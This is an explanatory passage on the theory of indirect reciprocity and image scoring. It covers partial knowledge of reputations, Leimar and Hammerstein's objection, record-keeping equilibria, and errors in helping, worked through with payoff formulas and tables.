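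Frequent arrivals of defectors protect cooperation most clearly, however, if defection is the only behaviour that keeps arriving from outside. Frequent mutation also turns discriminators into cooperators, so a population made up mostly of discriminators loses them faster than it would by drift alone. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator*, find the same middle zone and assume that mutations are too rare to shift the shares by themselves.

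### A random number of rounds

The middle zone depends on the assumption that all players live for exactly N rounds. Nowak and Sigmund also solved the model, still with p = 1, for a constant chance w that another round follows, so that a life lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average.

An act of help has the same value in every round, wbz − c. It costs c, and with probability w there is a next round, in which the player has a chance z of meeting a discriminator, who will return b. If this value is positive, players who help more often earn more, so cooperators do best, discriminators second best and defectors worst. If it is negative, the order is reversed. If z is exactly c/(wb), the value is zero and all three strategies earn the same, whatever the shares of cooperators and defectors.

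In the triangle, the points with z = c/(wb) form a horizontal line of resting points. With w = 1/2, which means two rounds on average, the line lies at z = 1/2. Defectors disappear at once above the line and take over below it. The Pyrrhic victories no longer occur, and defectors now take over throughout the former middle zone.

With exactly two rounds, discriminators refuse defectors only in the second and last round, when a bad score can no longer hurt them. They lose nothing by refusing, and this gives them the lead over cooperators that ends the invasion. With a random number of rounds, a player who refuses may well lose help in later rounds. Above the line, discriminators lose more in later help than they save by refusing a defector, so they earn less than the cooperators who helped him.

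Discriminators still gain a little each time they repel defectors above the line, because defectors decline faster than anyone else. But that gain is about as small as the invasion itself, so frequent attempts no longer offer much protection. In Brandt and Sigmund's version, players enter the population one at a time instead of all starting together. If everyone knows all scores and makes no mistakes, the gain disappears and the discriminators' share never changes, while defectors replace cooperators below the line and cooperators replace defectors above it.

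Brandt and Sigmund remark that experimenters can easily have all players start and finish together, but that this is unlikely in nature. The rise and fall of defectors in the middle zone is therefore a result about groups that do start and finish together, but the drift that makes cooperative populations vulnerable occurs in every version with p = 1.

### The likeness to tit for tat

Tit for tat does for pairs what discriminators do for a population. Nowak and Sigmund compared the two by letting cooperators, defectors and tit-for-tat players play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with each player keeping one partner for life. With the defectors' payoff again set to zero, cooperators earn (wbz − c)/(1 − w), exactly as in the model with a random number of rounds. Tit-for-tat players earn

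cwy/(1 − w)

more than cooperators, where z is now their own share.

For w = 1/2 these payoffs are bz − 2c and bz − 2c + cy, the same as in the two-round model with full trust. The two games therefore have the same dynamics, including the boundaries at 1/3 and 1/2 and the Pyrrhic victories between them, although players never meet again in one game and always keep the same partner in the other.

For other values of w the games differ. Tit-for-tat players outgrow defectors when their share exceeds c(1 − w)/(w(b − c)) (Sigmund 1998, *The Social Life of Automata*). The table compares the games for b = 4 and c = 1. In all of them, defectors cannot begin to spread if z is above the value in the second column.

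| Rounds per life (average) | Defectors cannot spread above | They win below: scores, fixed rounds | They win below: scores, random rounds | They win below: tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

As lives get longer, tit for tat needs a smaller share of the population to beat defectors, and its middle zone widens. Discriminators always need a share of at least c/b, here a quarter. A tit-for-tat player who refuses to help a defector harms her standing only with that defector, who would not have helped her anyway, but a discriminator who does the same loses her good score with everyone.

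Tit for tat has the same weakness as the discriminators' strategy. When only tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators are present, both do equally well, so unconditional cooperators can spread by drift. Brandt and Sigmund recall that John Maynard Smith, the biologist who introduced evolutionarily stable strategies, accepted Axelrod and Hamilton's claim that tit for tat was one, although the appendix to his 1982 book showed that the two strategies do equally well. Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein criticised him in 1984 for accepting the claim.

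### What selection leaves to chance

In the model with full trust, selection alone does not produce a cycle. It always takes the population either to all defectors or to a mixture without defectors, and then stops. Other forces must drive the rest of the cycle.

| Step in the cycle | What drives it |
|---|---|
| Cooperators replace discriminators while everyone helps | Drift |
| A few defectors appear | Mutation |
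| Defectors take over if discriminators are scarce | Selection |
| Discriminators return to a population of defectors | Mutation |
| They grow to a third of the population | Drift, against selection |
| They drive out the defectors | Selection |

The decline of cooperation is better explained than its rise, because a finite population will eventually drift into a state where defectors can take over, unless defectors interrupt the drift first.

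Returning to cooperation is harder. In a population of defectors with some discriminators and no cooperators, a discriminator earns 3z − 1 more than a defector over two rounds, where z is the discriminators' share of the population. A lone discriminator therefore earns nearly 1 less than a defector, and discriminators still earn 0.5 less when they make up a sixth of the population. They do better than defectors only when they exceed a third. That takes seven discriminators in a population of 20 but 334 in a population of 1,000, and the chance that so many accumulate while selection works against them is very small. In the model's infinite population, the chance is zero.

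Sigmund's summary of the cycle in *Complex Adaptive Systems* makes the return to cooperation look easier than this. He writes that discriminators fight back as soon as defectors have reduced the number of unconditional cooperators. In the two-score model, this is true in the middle zone, where discriminators are still numerous. When their share is below a third, discriminators decline together with cooperators and never recover by selection. The 1998 simulation had an easier way back, through strict players with k = +1, but it does not exist with only two scores.

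For tit for tat, there is better evidence that chance can complete the cycle. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in finite populations with mutation. The populations moved from defectors to tit for tat, then to unconditional cooperators, and back to defectors. They could spend almost all their time near tit for tat, even though defection was the only strategy that did strictly better against itself than any rival did against it. Brandt and Sigmund add that this requires a large enough population, a long enough game and rare enough mutation.

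In a long repeated game, a few tit-for-tat mutants can take over a population of defectors and restore cooperation. When b = 4 and c = 1, discriminators who judge by the two-score rule can do this only if they make up at least a quarter of the population, however many rounds they play.

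## Partial knowledge: when players see only some of the record

In the model so far, every player knows every score. Nowak and Sigmund call this an idealisation, because usually only a few people witness an act. They ran the 1998 simulation again with a limited number of witnesses, and calculated how much players need to know for cooperation to survive.

### Ten onlookers

The rules are the same as in the long simulation, with b = 1, c = 0.1 and occasional mutation, except that about ten randomly chosen onlookers see each act. Only they and the recipient update the donor's score, so a player can have different scores with different people. Ann may have a score of +2 with Ben, who has seen her help twice, and 0 with Carol, who has never seen her as a donor. Donors treat people they know nothing about the same way as newcomers.

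Nowak and Sigmund ran this version for ten million generations in populations of 20, 50 and 100. In each generation, a player was a donor ten times and a recipient ten times on average. Averaged over the run, cooperative thresholds (0 or less) made up 90% of the population of 20, 47% of the population of 50 and 18% of the population of 100. Mutation alone would produce about 50%, so selection favoured helping in the smallest population and worked against it in the largest.

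They attribute this to information reaching a smaller part of a larger group. Ten onlookers are half of a population of 20 but a tenth of a population of 100. Over a lifetime, a player sees about five of another player's ten decisions in the smallest population, two in the middle one and one in the largest. The table shows roughly what a lone defector then earns when all other players have the same threshold. The others earn about 9 each. The figures ignore what recipients themselves remember, which would lower them slightly.

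| Threshold of everyone else | 20 players | 50 players | 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| −1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| −2 | 5.7 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| −3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| −4 | 8.2 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| −5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

In a population of 20, a defector does worse than the other players unless they help everyone. In a population of 100, it does clearly worse only if the others all have the strictest cooperative threshold. If their threshold is −1, it does as well as they do. Thresholds drift freely while everybody helps, so defectors can soon invade a large population. More encounters would make invasion harder, because players would witness more refusals.

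Population size also matters independently of information, because discriminators need chance to return after a collapse, and chance has a larger effect in a small population. A run with 100 players and 50 onlookers would separate the two effects, but the 1998 paper does not include one.

### How much players must know

The two-score model gives an exact condition. In this model a donor knows the recipient's score with a fixed probability q, whereas in the simulation knowledge grows over a lifetime. Discriminators help anyone whose score they don't know. In each round a player is either a donor or a recipient, with equal probability, and another round follows with probability w.

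Suppose everyone else is a discriminator and Ann is the donor. If she refuses, she saves c and has a bad score until her next turn as donor. Each time she is a recipient before then, there is a probability q that the donor knows her score and refuses her, so she loses qb on average.

Let R be the number of such turns she can expect. Another round follows with probability w, and half the time she is the recipient in it, after which her prospects are the same as before. So R = (w/2) × (1 + R), which gives R = w/(2 − w). Helping is therefore worthwhile if

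qb × w/(2 − w) > c.

However long lives are, w/(2 − w) is less than 1. Helping can therefore be worthwhile only if

q > c/b.

The same inequality gives the minimum length of a life. If L is the average number of rounds, then w/(2 − w) equals (L − 1)/(L + 1), and solving for L gives

L > (bq + c)/(bq − c).

With b = 4 and c = 1, q must exceed 1/4. At q = 1/2, a bad score loses Ann an average of 2 each time she is a recipient, so she gains by helping if she expects to be a recipient more than half a time, on average, before she is a donor again. This requires players to live for more than three rounds on average.

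If only a share z of the population discriminates, qz replaces q in the first inequality. A discriminator who knows half the scores therefore deters defectors half as much as one who knows them all. The last column of the table gives the share of discriminators that keeps defectors out when lives last 20 rounds on average.

| Chance of knowing a score (q) | Average rounds must exceed | Discriminators needed at 20 rounds |
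|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 28% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 55% |
| 0.3 | 11 | 92% |
| 0.26 | 51 | impossible |
| 0.25 or less | impossible | impossible |

When knowledge is partial, defectors can therefore spread after less drift. With full knowledge, unconditional cooperators can replace 72% of a population of discriminators before defectors can spread. At q = 1/2 they can replace only 45%, and at q = 0.3 only 8%.

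One benefit of partial knowledge is that it limits the spread of bad scores. In a population of 90% discriminators and 10% defectors with full knowledge, only 63% of players have a good score by the tenth round, and the share keeps falling towards zero. At q = 1/2, the share is 83% in the tenth round and settles at 82%, because discriminators help many players they would have refused if they had known their scores.

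### Acquaintance instead of kinship

Nowak and Sigmund compare their condition with Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton formulated in the 1960s to explain why animals help their relatives. The rule states that selection favours helping a relative if relatedness exceeds c/b. Relatedness is the probability that a gene in the donor is also present in the recipient through common descent. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins, so with b = 4 and c = 1 selection favours helping full siblings but not cousins. The condition for indirect reciprocity has the same form, with the chance of knowing someone's score in place of relatedness.

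Pollock and Dugatkin had found a similar condition for observer tit for tat in 1992, but they did not model the separate rounds of a player's life, so their condition set no minimum number of rounds. Nowak's 2006 review, *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, later covered both kinds of helping and derived one simple rule for each of five mechanisms.

The condition q > c/b is less like Hamilton's rule, r > c/b, than the formulas suggest. A gene for helping siblings can spread while it is still rare, because some of the siblings who benefit carry it too. The condition q > c/b, however, assumes that everyone else already discriminates. A lone discriminator among defectors does worse than they do, however much she knows about their records.

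The condition q > c/b is necessary for a population of discriminators to resist defectors, but it does not ensure that the population will go on discriminating. Unconditional cooperators can still replace discriminators by drift, because the condition puts no limit on generosity. Hamilton's rule does set such a limit, since an animal that helps cousins as readily as siblings leaves fewer copies of its genes than one that helps only siblings.

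### When the judges lack information too

People who judge a donor may not know the recipient's reputation either. This doesn't matter under image scoring, where the donor's act alone determines the new score, but it does if people judge a refusal by who was refused.

Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, tested every combination of strategy and judgement rule in a simple model. A recipient is good, bad or unknown, and a strategy specifies whether to help in each case, which makes eight strategies. A judgement rule specifies whether a donor becomes good or bad after helping or refusing each kind of recipient, which makes 64 rules. For each of the 512 combinations, they checked whether the strategy did strictly better than the seven others in a population that used it, and whether its users always helped one another, apart from rare mistakes in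 judgement.

Only one strategy passed both tests under any rule. It helps good and unknown recipients and refuses bad ones, as the discriminators of 1998 did. When donor and judge always have the same information about the recipient, it works under three rules, again provided that q > c/b. Image scoring isn't one of them, because it rewards donors as much for helping a bad recipient as for helping a good one. Anyone who gains by protecting a good score therefore does best by helping everybody.

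When donor and judge each know the recipient's reputation independently, with probability q, seven rules work, but a donor can now get a bad reputation for refusing a known defector. Suppose Ann knows that Ben is a defector and refuses him, while Carol, who judges Ann, knows nothing about Ben. If Carol is suspicious, she gives Ann a bad reputation. At q = 1/2 this happens in half of Ann's refusals of known defectors, and the bad reputation then costs her half of b. With b = 4 she loses 1 on average, which is exactly what she saves by refusing. If b is larger, she does better by helping defectors.

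Carol can also be trusting, and regard any treatment of a stranger as good. This protects Ann, but also defectors. A refusal now has consequences only if Carol knows the recipient's reputation and a later donor knows Ann's. Therefore q × q must exceed c/b, so with b = 4 and c = 1 players must know more than half of all reputations instead of a quarter. Nakamura and Masuda conclude that trusting judgement gives higher payoffs where it works, while suspicious judgement can sustain cooperation with less knowledge.

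### Unseen acts and missing reputations

A refusal can go unpunished because nobody saw it, or because the next donor knows nothing about the person who refused. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, found that only the second problem, missing reputations, makes cooperation harder. In their model, everyone shares the same opinion of each player, the game goes on indefinitely, and judgements take the recipient's reputation into account.

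Suppose people see only a quarter of all acts, and a player's reputation stays as it was after an unseen act. Refusing goes unnoticed three times out of four, but a bad reputation lasts four times as long, because a player has to help four times, on average, to be seen helping once. The two effects cancel exactly, so the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation requires doesn't change. Kim and Murase point out that this depends on long lives, since players with few rounds left may never get the chance to repair a bad reputation and so have no reason to help. It also depends on shared opinions, because unseen acts make observers who judge separately disagree more.

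Missing reputations are more harmful than old ones, because an old reputation still rewards or deters its owner. If a recipient's reputation is available with probability q, and people otherwise treat the recipient as unknown, cooperation again requires q > c/b. The onlooker simulations had both problems, since players kept their old opinion of someone whose latest act they had missed, and had no opinion of someone they had never seen as a donor.

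Kim and Murase then allowed donors to punish. A donor can pay a cost α to reduce the recipient's payoff by β, and the norm is to help good and unknown recipients and to punish bad ones. Donors who merely refuse a bad recipient lose their good reputation, since otherwise nobody would pay to punish. A good reputation is now worth b + β per turn as recipient instead of b, so the condition becomes

q(b + β) > c and q(b + β) > α.

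With b = 4, c = 1, β = 4 and α = 0.5, q has to exceed only 1/8 instead of 1/4. The threat of punishment also barely reduces payoffs, because hardly anyone has a bad reputation in a population where everyone helps good and unknown recipients.

Other kinds of faulty information give different results. The table follows Kim and Murase's comparison, which draws partly on earlier studies.

| What goes wrong | Benefit-to-cost ratio needed | Does costly punishment help? |
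|---|---|---|
| People miss some acts and keep their old opinion | Unchanged | Not needed |
| The recipient's reputation is unavailable | Higher | Yes |
| Observers mistake a refusal for help | Higher | Yes |
| Observers assign some reputations at random | Higher | No |
| Donors sometimes fail to help when they mean to | Higher | No |

Punishment fails in the last two cases because players who did nothing wrong acquire bad reputations. Suppose observers judge correctly only 20% of the time and otherwise toss a coin. With the values above, reputation cannot sustain helping without punishment, because observers would have to judge correctly 25% of the time. With punishment it can, but at any time 40% of players have a bad reputation. Averaged over all encounters, the 60% that end in help yield 1.8 and the 40% that end in punishment destroy 1.8, so the players are no better off than if nobody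 ever helped.

This explains why earlier studies of punishment seemed to disagree. In 2009 Hisashi Ohtsuki, Yoh Iwasa and Nowak modelled observers who assign some reputations wrongly, and found that punishment makes a population better off only in a narrow range of conditions. Murase's *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (2024) found that punishment works well when observers mistake some refusals for help. That mistake lets some guilty players escape but harms no innocent ones.

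### Knowing only the group's record

Sometimes people know how well a group did but not who contributed. Nax, Perc and colleagues studied this in *Stability of cooperation under image scoring in group interactions* (2015), using a public goods game, in which several players decide at once whether to contribute to a common pool. In their simulations, 1,500 players formed groups of five. Each player had one unit to keep or contribute, and the game multiplied the contributions by four and divided the total equally among the group. Each player earns 4 if all five contribute and 1 if none do. A lone defector among four contributors earns 4.2, while the contributors earn 3.2 each.

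Every player had a score of 0 or 1, and the program grouped players by score. Under individual scoring, players who contributed more than the average received a 1. This grouped contributors together and defectors together, and contributors took over the population. Under group scoring, every member received a 1 if their group had contributed more than the average group. A lone defector among four contributors could now keep the 4.2 and also receive a 1. Contributors died out in the simulations from both starting shares tested.

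A little individual information was enough to reverse this. Nax and colleagues based a player's score on the player's own contribution with probability p, and on the group's contribution otherwise. In large populations, contributors could take over even when p was very small. The lower limit on p is 2/n in a population of n, or about one score in 750 for 1,500 players. In small populations, cooperation collapsed abruptly when p fell below a critical value.

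A larger population makes cooperation easier in the public goods game, where p does not depend on population size, because contributors have more time to find one another before they die out. In the 1998 simulations, a larger population made cooperation harder because the number of onlookers stayed at ten, so each player knew less about the others as the population grew.

The sorting by score also punishes defectors, as discriminators do in the donation game, but no player has to refuse help and lose a good score by doing so. Nax and colleagues leave open how such sorting would come about.

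## Leimar and Hammerstein's test: does it pay to look at the recipient's score?

In the donation game, a player who refuses to help a defector lowers their own score. In *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (2001), Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein asked why a self-interested player would ever do this. The incentive problem remains even if everybody knows every score and nobody makes mistakes.

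### The argument

Suppose Ann is the donor and Ben, the recipient, has a bad score. Three features of image scoring determine whether she should help him.

1. Later donors look only at Ann's score, so the help she can expect depends on that score and on nothing else about her past.
2. Refusing Ben lowers her score exactly as much as refusing a good recipient would, and helping him raises it just as much.
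3. Helping Ben costs her c, the same as helping anyone else.

Ben's score therefore makes no difference to what Ann gains or loses. Let V(s) be the payoff she can expect in the rest of her life if her score is s. Helping leaves her with V(s + 1) − c, and refusing leaves her with V(s − 1), so she should help if

V(s + 1) − V(s − 1) > c.

Here s is Ann's own score. The recipient's score does not appear, so she should watch her own score and ignore his.

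In the two-score model, let b = 4 and c = 1, and suppose that everyone else is a discriminator who knows all the scores and that lives last ten rounds on average (w = 0.9). Ann can expect to be a recipient w/(2 − w) = 0.82 times before her next turn as donor, so a good score is worth 0.82 × 4 = 3.27 to her until then. Helping brings her 3.27 − 1 = 2.27 whether the recipient is Ben, whose score is bad, or Carol, whose score is good, so she should help both. If lives were so short that a good score was worth less than 1, she should help neither. A discriminator helps Carol but refuses Ben, and so gives up 2.27 each time she meets a recipient with a bad score.

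Some models avoid this problem by assuming that players refuse bad recipients. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), simulated agents start by refusing everybody and learn under image scoring to help good recipients, which makes them discriminators. But the simulation is set up so that they always refuse bad recipients. If Leimar and Hammerstein are right, agents who could choose in both cases would have no reason to treat good and bad recipients differently.

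### A player who watches only their own score

With the long scale of the 1998 simulation, Ann can do better than helping everyone. If all the others have k = 0, she needs a score of at least 0 to receive help. At 0 she should help, because a refusal would take her to −1. At 1 she can refuse anybody and still have a score of 0. Helping at 1 would only let her refuse once more later, which is worth at most c, and nothing if she is never a donor again.

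So Ann helps when her score is 0 or less and refuses when it is higher, whoever the recipient is. Players using Nowak and Sigmund's "and" strategies also stopped helping when their own score was high enough, but they checked the recipient's score as well.

Suppose 100 players have 500 encounters with b = 1 and c = 0.25, the values in Leimar and Hammerstein's simulations. Each player is then a donor five times and a recipient five times on average. The table gives the approximate payoff of a lone newcomer.

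| Everyone else | Their payoff | Lone defector | Lone own-score player | Lone player with k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 3.75 | 0.99 | 4.31 | – |
| Own-score players | 2.06 | 2.75 | – | 1.50 |
| Defectors | 0 | – | −0.69 | −0.25 |

Among players with k = 0, the own-score player receives as much help as everyone else but gives only 55% as much. Defectors cannot invade this population directly, but they can once own-score players have replaced it, because own-score players ignore the defectors' records. Players with k = 0 cannot reinvade a population of own-score players. Everyone there has a score of 0 or 1, so players with k = 0 would help everybody and get nothing extra for it.

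### A hundred linked groups

Leimar and Hammerstein simulated 100 groups of 100 players, linked by migration. Each group played 500 rounds per generation, with one donor and one recipient per round. A strategy based only on the donor's own score invaded a population in which everyone had k = 0.

Linking the groups weakens the random drift to which Leimar and Hammerstein attributed image scoring's success in the 1998 simulations. Discriminators also need this drift to return to a population of defectors. In the two-score model with these payoffs and five rounds per life, they can spread only once they make up about 31% of the population. An isolated group of 100 needs 32 discriminators, which chance will occasionally produce, while a freely mixing population of 10,000 needs more than 3,000. Linked groups fall between these extremes. A group that reaches the threshold by chance may send out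 many discriminators, but they arrive a few at a time in groups of defectors, where they earn less than their neighbours. Meanwhile, defectors keep arriving in the group they left.

Human groups usually exchange members, through marriage for example, so linked groups are probably more realistic than the single isolated group of 1998.

The 1998 simulation also had a lower cost, c = 0.1. A low cost makes it easier for discriminators to return and gives own-score players less to gain. The table shows the first effect in the two-score model and the second on the long scale, both for b = 1.

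| Cost of helping | Discriminators needed in a group of 100 | Own-score player's lead over players with k = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.5% |

In a group of 100, chance largely outweighs selection when a strategy's advantage is below about 1%. At a cost of 0.01, two lucky mutants can therefore be enough to restore cooperation, and selection barely favours the players who undermine it. Image scoring can then do well even though Leimar and Hammerstein's argument still holds, because the mistake of looking at the recipient's score lowers a player's payoff too little to matter.

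### Players who estimate how others react

A more sophisticated player might work out how much a good score is worth before deciding whether to help. If a share z of the population discriminates, a good score is worth z × 3.27 to Ann, so she gains by helping when z is above 31%.

Above that level, players who make this estimate help everyone, including defectors, and keep a perfect score. If there are any defectors, these players earn more than discriminators, who damage their own scores by refusing to help defectors. They therefore replace the discriminators, whose reactions make a good score valuable. Once the discriminators' share falls below 31%, the remaining players estimate that a good score is no longer worth keeping and all stop helping, so cooperation collapses faster than it would by drift.

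### Returning without being stable

Defenders of image scoring can reply that a strategy can be common without being stable. Cooperation kept returning in the 1998 simulation, and the populations that Imhof and colleagues studied kept returning to tit for tat. On this view, the important measure is how often people help, averaged over many cycles.

The reply is sound, but it makes the question quantitative, and the answer depends on the assumptions. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, also simulated 100 groups of 100, and one child in ten had a parent drawn from the whole population. Cooperation rose and fell in cycles, and donors helped 52% of the time, although the benefit was only twice the cost.

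Two differences from Leimar and Hammerstein's set-up probably helped image scoring here. Roberts's players had about fifty turns in each role instead of five, so reputations had longer to matter. Roberts also deliberately left out strategies that depend on a player's own score, allowing only four thresholds for the recipient's score. Scores in this model record only a player's last act, because Roberts considers it unrealistic that players on a long scoring scale can save up good deeds and then stop helping.

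Recording only the last act removes the advantage of Leimar and Hammerstein's invader, because a player's next score no longer depends on the present one, so there is nothing to save up. But the recipient's score is still irrelevant to the donor, as in Ann's case, where scores also record only the last act, and the player who profits is now the one who helps everybody.

### Choosing whom to help

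Roberts's main proposal is to let donors choose their recipients. A donor looks at randomly drawn group members until one has a positive score, and helps that person. If the donor looks through roughly the whole group without finding one, the last person drawn becomes the recipient, and the donor applies the usual threshold.

With this change, donors helped 96% of the time instead of 52%, and the cycles disappeared. The average score of the people they helped rose from −0.13 to 0.92, on a scale from −1 to 1. Simulations that began with only defectors ended at the same level. Choice worked less well when donors had few people to choose from. They helped 95% of the time in groups of ten, but only 71% of the time in groups of four.

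Partner choice works because nobody has to refuse a defector. In a group that is half discriminators and half defectors, random pairing spreads bad scores among the discriminators, and their chance of helping halves every round. If the discriminators can choose partners, they go on helping one another. With b = 4 and c = 1, each of them earns 3 a round, and the defectors earn nothing once their records are known.

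Partner choice therefore makes a good score very valuable and removes the penalty for discriminating, but it doesn't give the donor a reason to prefer good recipients. Ann loses 1 and gets a good score whether she picks Carol or Ben. Helping Carol benefits Carol and also the group, by keeping defectors poor, but Ann gains no more than she would by helping Ben.

Another simulation fits this reading. Roberts let choosiness evolve as a separate trait, so that players either chose a recipient or accepted a random one. Choosy players settled at 49.7% of the population, about what mutation and chance alone would produce for a trait with two forms. Selection therefore seems to have done little to keep players choosy, but having about half the population choosy was enough to maintain most of the benefit. Donors still helped 88% of the time, with occasional invasions by defectors, and runs with more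 choosy helpers had more cooperation. Both choosiness and cooperation fell when looking for a better partner could make donors lose their turn, but Roberts found both to be robust.

### At best indifferent

In *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) restate the objection in game-theoretic terms. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing behaviour alone. The equilibrium is strict if any player who changed would lose, and weak if some could change without loss. Image scoring can be at best a weak equilibrium, because a player who helps some recipients and refuses others must be indifferent between helping and refusing.

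Ann is in that position if w = 0.4. She can then expect to be a recipient 0.25 times before her next turn as donor, so a good score is worth 0.25 × 4 = 1, which equals the cost of helping. She does equally well whether she helps Carol and refuses Ben or does the opposite. If lives become slightly longer, she should help both, and if they become slightly shorter, she should help neither. A tiny change in the payoffs can therefore eliminate a weak equilibrium, unless players adjust how often they forgive so that the tie persists.

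Later work treats this result as established. Models of indirect reciprocity for AI agents also start from it, and *The Reciprocity Gradient* lists the instability of image scoring among the facts it takes from earlier theory.

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, prove that a better record, such as a longer one or one that players compare with their own, cannot solve the problem in the donation game as long as each record depends only on its owner's acts. In their version, the two players who meet decide at the same time whether to help, as in the table for Ann and Ben at the start, and each sees both records.

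The only strict equilibrium is that everyone always refuses. To prove this, suppose two players with the same record meet in a strict equilibrium. Each has a single best choice, and their situations are identical, so they choose alike. If both help, a player with that record should help every partner, good or bad, because helping costs c and changes the record in the same way whatever the partner does. If both refuse, a player with that record should refuse every partner. Players with a given record therefore treat all partners alike. This means nobody's own record affects how others treat them, so refusing always gives a higher payoff.

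The theorem applies to strict equilibria. Weak equilibria in the donation game can still contain cooperation, and the proof does not determine how often a population will reach them by chance.

### What simple records can do

The proof works only if helping costs the same whatever the partner does. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, point out that this makes the donation game a borderline case. If it costs more to help a partner who refuses than one who helps, a player can have a strict reason to treat the two differently. Their example is mobbing a predator, which is much riskier for an animal that does it alone.

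They propose a rule for such games. A player's record is the number of times the player has refused to help, and it is good as long as that number is below K. Two players who meet help each other if both records are good, and otherwise both refuse. Helping never improves a record. Mistakes occasionally add a refusal that never happened, so everyone's record eventually turns bad if they live long enough. But newcomers with clean records keep arriving.

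K must be high enough that mistakes don't soon give most players bad records, but low enough that newcomers can't refuse many times before their records turn bad. A player one step from a bad record must also not be tempted to help a partner with a bad record just to protect their own.

To state when the rule works, let t be the gain from refusing a partner who helps, and l the loss from helping a partner who refuses, both divided by what each player earns when both help. With long lives and rare mistakes, some K sustains cooperation if

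t < l/(1 + l),

and the largest possible share of players with good records is then l/(1 + l).

In the donation game both t and l equal c/(b − c), and the right-hand side of the condition is c/b. The condition fails for every b and c because c/(b − c) is larger than c/b. With b = 4 and c = 1, for example, the two values are 1/3 and 1/4. Simple records therefore do not support robust cooperation in the game that Nowak and Sigmund studied.

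Suppose that helping a partner who refuses costs more than 1, and nothing else changes. The rule starts to work when that cost exceeds 1.5. At a cost of 3, l is 1, and up to half the players can have good records, so both players help in up to a quarter of encounters. Clark and colleagues (2021) also allow more elaborate rules, such as ones that use only every tenth entry in a record. With these rules and payoffs, any cost above 1 is enough for nearly everyone to help, again if lives are long and mistakes are rare.

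Another solution is to let players walk away, which leaves both with less than they would get by helping each other. Players have no reason to walk away from a helper, since helping earns more, so walking away need not count as a bad act in their records. They can then avoid people with bad records without harming their own records, much as Roberts's choosy donors do. For the equilibrium to be strict, a player whose partner walks away must also do better by walking away than by staying.

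The remaining option is to record more than the player's own acts. Clark and colleagues prove that cooperation becomes possible in the donation game if the record also includes what each past partner did, because others can then tell refusing someone who refuses from refusing someone who helps. They compare this with online marketplaces. eBay users see how a trader has behaved but not how that trader's earlier partners behaved, while Airbnb users can also look up the feedback a partner left about others.

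## Help that fails: errors in carrying out a decision

Donors in the two-score model always do what they decide to do. Real people who mean to help may forget, come too late or run out of money. An observer who records only whether they helped lowers their score.

In *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator*, Brandt and Sigmund assume that each attempt to help fails with probability ε, but that refusals never turn into help, since people rarely help someone by accident. They found that allowing this second error as well makes no appreciable difference to indirect reciprocity.

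### One failure, four bad scores

Suppose that Ann, Ben, Carol and Dan are all discriminators, know one another's scores and start with good scores. Then one of Ann's attempts to help fails.

| Encounter | Donor | Recipient | What happens | Donor's new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | Ben, good | Ann tries to help, but the help never arrives | bad |
| 2 | Carol | Ann, bad | Carol refuses | bad |
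| 3 | Dan | Carol, bad | Dan refuses | bad |
| 4 | Ben | Dan, bad | Ben refuses | bad |

All four now have bad scores, although none is a defector and only one had an accident. The group has lost four acts of help, each worth a combined gain of 3.

Ann can recover by helping the next good recipient she meets, but by then Carol has a bad score because of her. If everyone is a donor once and a recipient once per round, each bad score leads to one new bad score in the next round. A single failure therefore leaves one player with a bad score in every later round, and every further failure adds another. With ε = 0.05, the share of players with a good score shrinks by 5% each round, to 60% after ten rounds and 36% after twenty. Sigmund notes that in a population of only discriminators, everyone ends up with a bad image.

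Two tit-for-tat players also retaliate against each other for a long time after one of them slips, but they harm only each other.

A chain of refusals stops when the next donor is an unconditional cooperator, or a discriminator who doesn't know the recipient's score. It therefore continues with probability qz. Let B be the share of players with a bad score in a population without defectors. A donor gets a bad score if the attempt to help fails, or if it would have succeeded but the donor refuses a recipient known to be bad. In the long run this gives

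B = ε + (1 − ε) × qz × B,

so that B = ε/(1 − (1 − ε)qz).

At q = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, about 21% of players have a bad score if everyone discriminates, but only 8% if half the population are unconditional cooperators. Unconditional cooperators weaken the defence against defectors, but they also limit the damage that discriminators' refusals do to reputations.

### Selection against discriminators

Brandt and Sigmund let players enter a large population one at a time, so a donor meets recipients of all ages. In each round, every player meets one player as a donor and another as a recipient. Discriminators help players whose score they don't know. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, found that selection should favour such trust between strangers if indirect reciprocity evolves at all.

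Let h be the share of players with a good score. A discriminator tries to help if she doesn't know the recipient's score, or knows that it is good, so her chance of trying is

F = 1 − q + qh.

A player's score is good if she tried to help in the previous round and succeeded. The average amounts per round from the second round of a player's life onwards are as follows.

| | Pays | Receives |
|---|---|---|
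| **Cooperator** | c(1 − ε) | b(1 − ε) × [x + z(1 − q) + zq(1 − ε)] |
| **Defector** | 0 | b(1 − ε) × [x + z(1 − q)] |
| **Discriminator** | c(1 − ε)F | b(1 − ε) × [x + z(1 − q) + zq(1 − ε)F] |

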